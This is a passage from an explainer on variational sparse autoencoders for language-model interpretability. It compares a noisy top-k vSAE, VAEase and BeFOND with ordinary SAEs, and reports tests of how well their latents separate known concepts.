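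This result is expected because the two objectives are mathematically the same. The intermediate steps are more informative, because someone comparing a vSAE with an ordinary SAE could easily mistake the effect of the decoder's initial scale for an effect of the KL term. The first version of the paper attributed the vSAE's many unused latents to the KL term.

### What sampling does to the reconstruction

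Baker and Li then turned sampling on, so that the top-k rule ranked noisy values. The share of variance explained fell from 0.900 for the ordinary top-k SAE to 0.329, with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Removing the KL term raised the share to 0.351, recovering 3.9% of the drop, so the noise caused almost all of it.

In an ordinary VAE, a little noise in a latent slightly changes the output. Noise before a top-k choice can instead remove a latent from the code or insert one that has nothing to do with the token. Suppose the 256th-largest latent has the value 0.5002 and the 257th has 0.5000. With noise of size 0.05, either one is almost equally likely to rank higher. Such small gaps are typical. In a trained top-k SAE without noise, the gap at the cutoff was 80 to 540 times smaller than 0.05, the lowest noise level that the vSAE's code allowed.

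The noise did more than swap latents with nearly equal values near the cutoff, which might have done little harm. In one vSAE trained with σ = 0.22, only 29% of the latents selected for a token were among the 256 with the largest means. Another 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of the noise. Each of these adds a direction to the reconstruction that is unrelated to the token.

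Baker and Li also passed the same token through this model twice and measured the overlap between the two sets of selected latents, defined as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.109, which corresponds to about 50 shared latents out of 256. Two random sets of 256 from the 2,048 latents would share 32 on average, for an overlap of 0.067. A person could hardly interpret a code in which about four-fifths of the selected latents change between two passes over the same token.

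The encoder couldn't raise all its means enough to outweigh the noise, because the decoder's columns are held at length 1 and much larger values would make the reconstruction overshoot the activation.

### Top-k choices and learned thresholds

To see how the damage depended on the amount of noise, Baker and Li varied σ. They also tried a JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and switches on when its value exceeds it. Training aimed for 256 active latents per token:

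| Noise σ | Explained variance, top-k | Overlap, top-k | Explained variance, thresholds | Overlap, thresholds | Active latents, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.37 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 203 |
| 0.22 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.14 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.08 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 0.771 | 0.722 | 269 |
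| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |

For the top-k vSAE, explained variance and overlap rose together as the noise decreased. Baker and Li take this as evidence that scrambled selection causes the loss. The pattern fits their explanation, but any other harm from noise would also shrink as σ fell.

The results with thresholds suggest that scrambled selection explains only part of the loss. At σ = 0.05, the selected sets were far more stable with thresholds than with top-k, and the number of active latents was the same as without noise. Yet explained variance fell by 0.14, nearly as much as the 0.15 lost with top-k, so noise in the values themselves probably accounts for much of the loss at this level. At σ = 0.22, top-k did much worse than thresholds, which makes scrambled selection a more convincing explanation there.

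All these models used the same small language model, dictionary size and level of sparsity. The identity between the KL term and a squared penalty is algebra, so it holds at any scale, but the damage from noise depends on the gaps between latents. Larger dictionaries would probably make the gaps at the cutoff even smaller, but keeping 30 latents instead of 256 would put the cutoff among stronger latents, where the gaps may be wider. Baker and Li suggest putting the randomness in the decision to switch a latent on, separate from the latent's value, or using a prior that gives some probability to a value of exactly zero.

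### VAEase: using the noise level as a switch

A few months before the vSAE, Lu, Zhu and colleagues reported a better result with a different design (*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, 2025). They started from the ordinary VAE and asked why it doesn't produce sparse codes like an SAE's.

An inactive latent in a VAE is random noise rather than zero, and the decoder has to ignore it. Suppose a latent represents Arabic text and the encoder sets it to the prior for an English token. A linear decoder would then add a random amount of the "Arabic" direction to the reconstruction. It can prevent this only by setting the latent's column to zero, which makes the latent useless for Arabic too. A latent that is inactive for some inputs therefore tends to become inactive for all of them. A nonlinear decoder could learn to ignore a latent for some inputs only, but it would need another latent to distinguish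 those inputs from the rest.

VAEase, the model of Lu and colleagues, makes one change. Before a latent reaches the decoder, the model multiplies it by 1 minus its own σ:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z.

The decoder receives exactly zero when σ = 1 and 95% of the latent's value when σ = 0.05. The encoder can thus switch each latent on or off for each input, and a latent whose posterior matches the prior adds nothing to the KL term. Sparsity comes from the KL term, without an L1 penalty or a preset number k of active latents.

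This design avoids the vSAE's main problem because the random draw doesn't determine which latents are active. The encoder computes σ from the input alone, so two passes over the same token activate the same latents.

Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's noise approaches zero, the number of latents the best VAEase solution uses for each input equals the dimension of the data around it. The result requires enough latents for every group of data to have its own. In a test with three groups of points, each filling a four-dimensional subspace, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. The ordinary VAE used 13 for every group, about as many as all three groups need together. A top-k SAE with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because it didn't choose the same four latents for all the points in a group.

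They also trained the models on about 2.1 million activation vectors from Pythia, a family of small language models:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE with top-k rule | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents, so a KL term and sampling can work on language-model activations. But the models had only 300 latents for 512-dimensional vectors, whereas SAEs for interpretability normally have more latents than input dimensions. Lu and colleagues also didn't examine what the latents meant. They assume that fewer active latents are easier to explain, which is plausible, but a code can use few latents and still mix several concepts in each one.

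### On-or-off latents without sampling

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested a variational method at a more realistic size. In its model, BeFOND, each latent is either on or off, and the prior gives it a learned probability of being on. The objective is the negative ELBO with a weight β on the KL term. Because the decoder is linear, a formula gives the average reconstruction error exactly, without drawing samples.

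BeFOND also has no encoder. For each activation vector, it repeatedly adjusts the probability that each latent is on. This lets one latent explain away another. If the grass is wet, either rain or a sprinkler could be responsible, but a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less so. Similarly, when two latents have overlapping directions, evidence for one should reduce the probability of the other. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a single-pass encoder that judges each latent by one weighted sum of the inputs can't generally compute the correct probabilities for such latents.

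BeFOND was trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. It beat all the SAEs in the comparison on two tests, which measured how well single latents detect known concepts and whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. With about 524,000 latents, it matched a published set of SAEs on the first test after training on 6 million tokens, while those SAEs were trained on 8 billion. Its scores kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents, but the SAEs' scores levelled off.

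This is the strongest evidence that a variational objective can help find concepts in language models. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term, because BeFOND also differs from the SAEs in how it infers the latents and updates the dictionary.

### Separating four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well ordinary SAEs separate concepts. They generated sentences from a grammar so that they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), then examined SAE latents for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

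Most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, so the SAEs scored high on the disentanglement part of DCI. They scored low on completeness because each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier generally needed about 10 latents to predict a concept as well as it could.

The team next changed the latents and measured the effect on the language model. For each concept, they took the latent that correlated with it most, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and put the altered activations back into the model. Classifiers at the last layer then measured how much each concept had changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. The averages, for SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were only weakly correlated, were:

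| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.45 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unrelated changes added up to four times the intended one. The sum covers seven to nine values, such as "past tense" and "positive sentiment", so a typical unrelated change was smaller than the intended one. Even so, using the "science" latent to change a text's domain could also change its sentiment.

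The latents did not interfere with one another, since changing two together had almost exactly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). But each latent affected several concepts by itself, so a latent that reliably detects one concept may be a poor way to control that concept.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that four concepts in artificial sentences are a narrow test. They also didn't include a variational SAE, so their results don't show whether a KL term would make latents more selective.

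Baker and Li compared a vSAE with an ordinary SAE on two standard tests, both of which remove a few latents linked to a concept. The first measures whether a classifier stops relying on an irrelevant attribute, and the second measures whether only the intended concept is affected. The vSAE had 1,474 latents in use, so they cut the ordinary SAE to the same number. The vSAE did better on the first test (0.10 against 0.02) but worse on the second (0.11 against 0.19). They also cite a 2026 audit by David Chanin, which recommends against both tests. In that audit, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on the first test than a perfect set of latents.

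### Known and unknown concepts

When researchers already know which concept they want, SAEs often do worse than simpler methods. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, classifiers trained with labels identified the four concepts much better than any single SAE latent. Peng and colleagues describe a larger comparison with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the original activations. This is unsurprising, since the encoder computes the latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain more information about a token.

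Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. In one study they describe, researchers trained an SAE on speeches in the US Congress and looked for latents that predicted the speaker's party. One latent responded to criticism of Congress for failing to act. People can easily understand this concept, but might not have thought to test it.

People can't name every latent because there are too many, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. The model compares texts that strongly activate a latent with texts that don't, and describes the difference. To score the description, researchers use a separate prompt to ask a language model which new texts fit it, then check the answers against the latent's actual values. A good score shows only that the description fits that latent, and the same concept may still be spread over many others.
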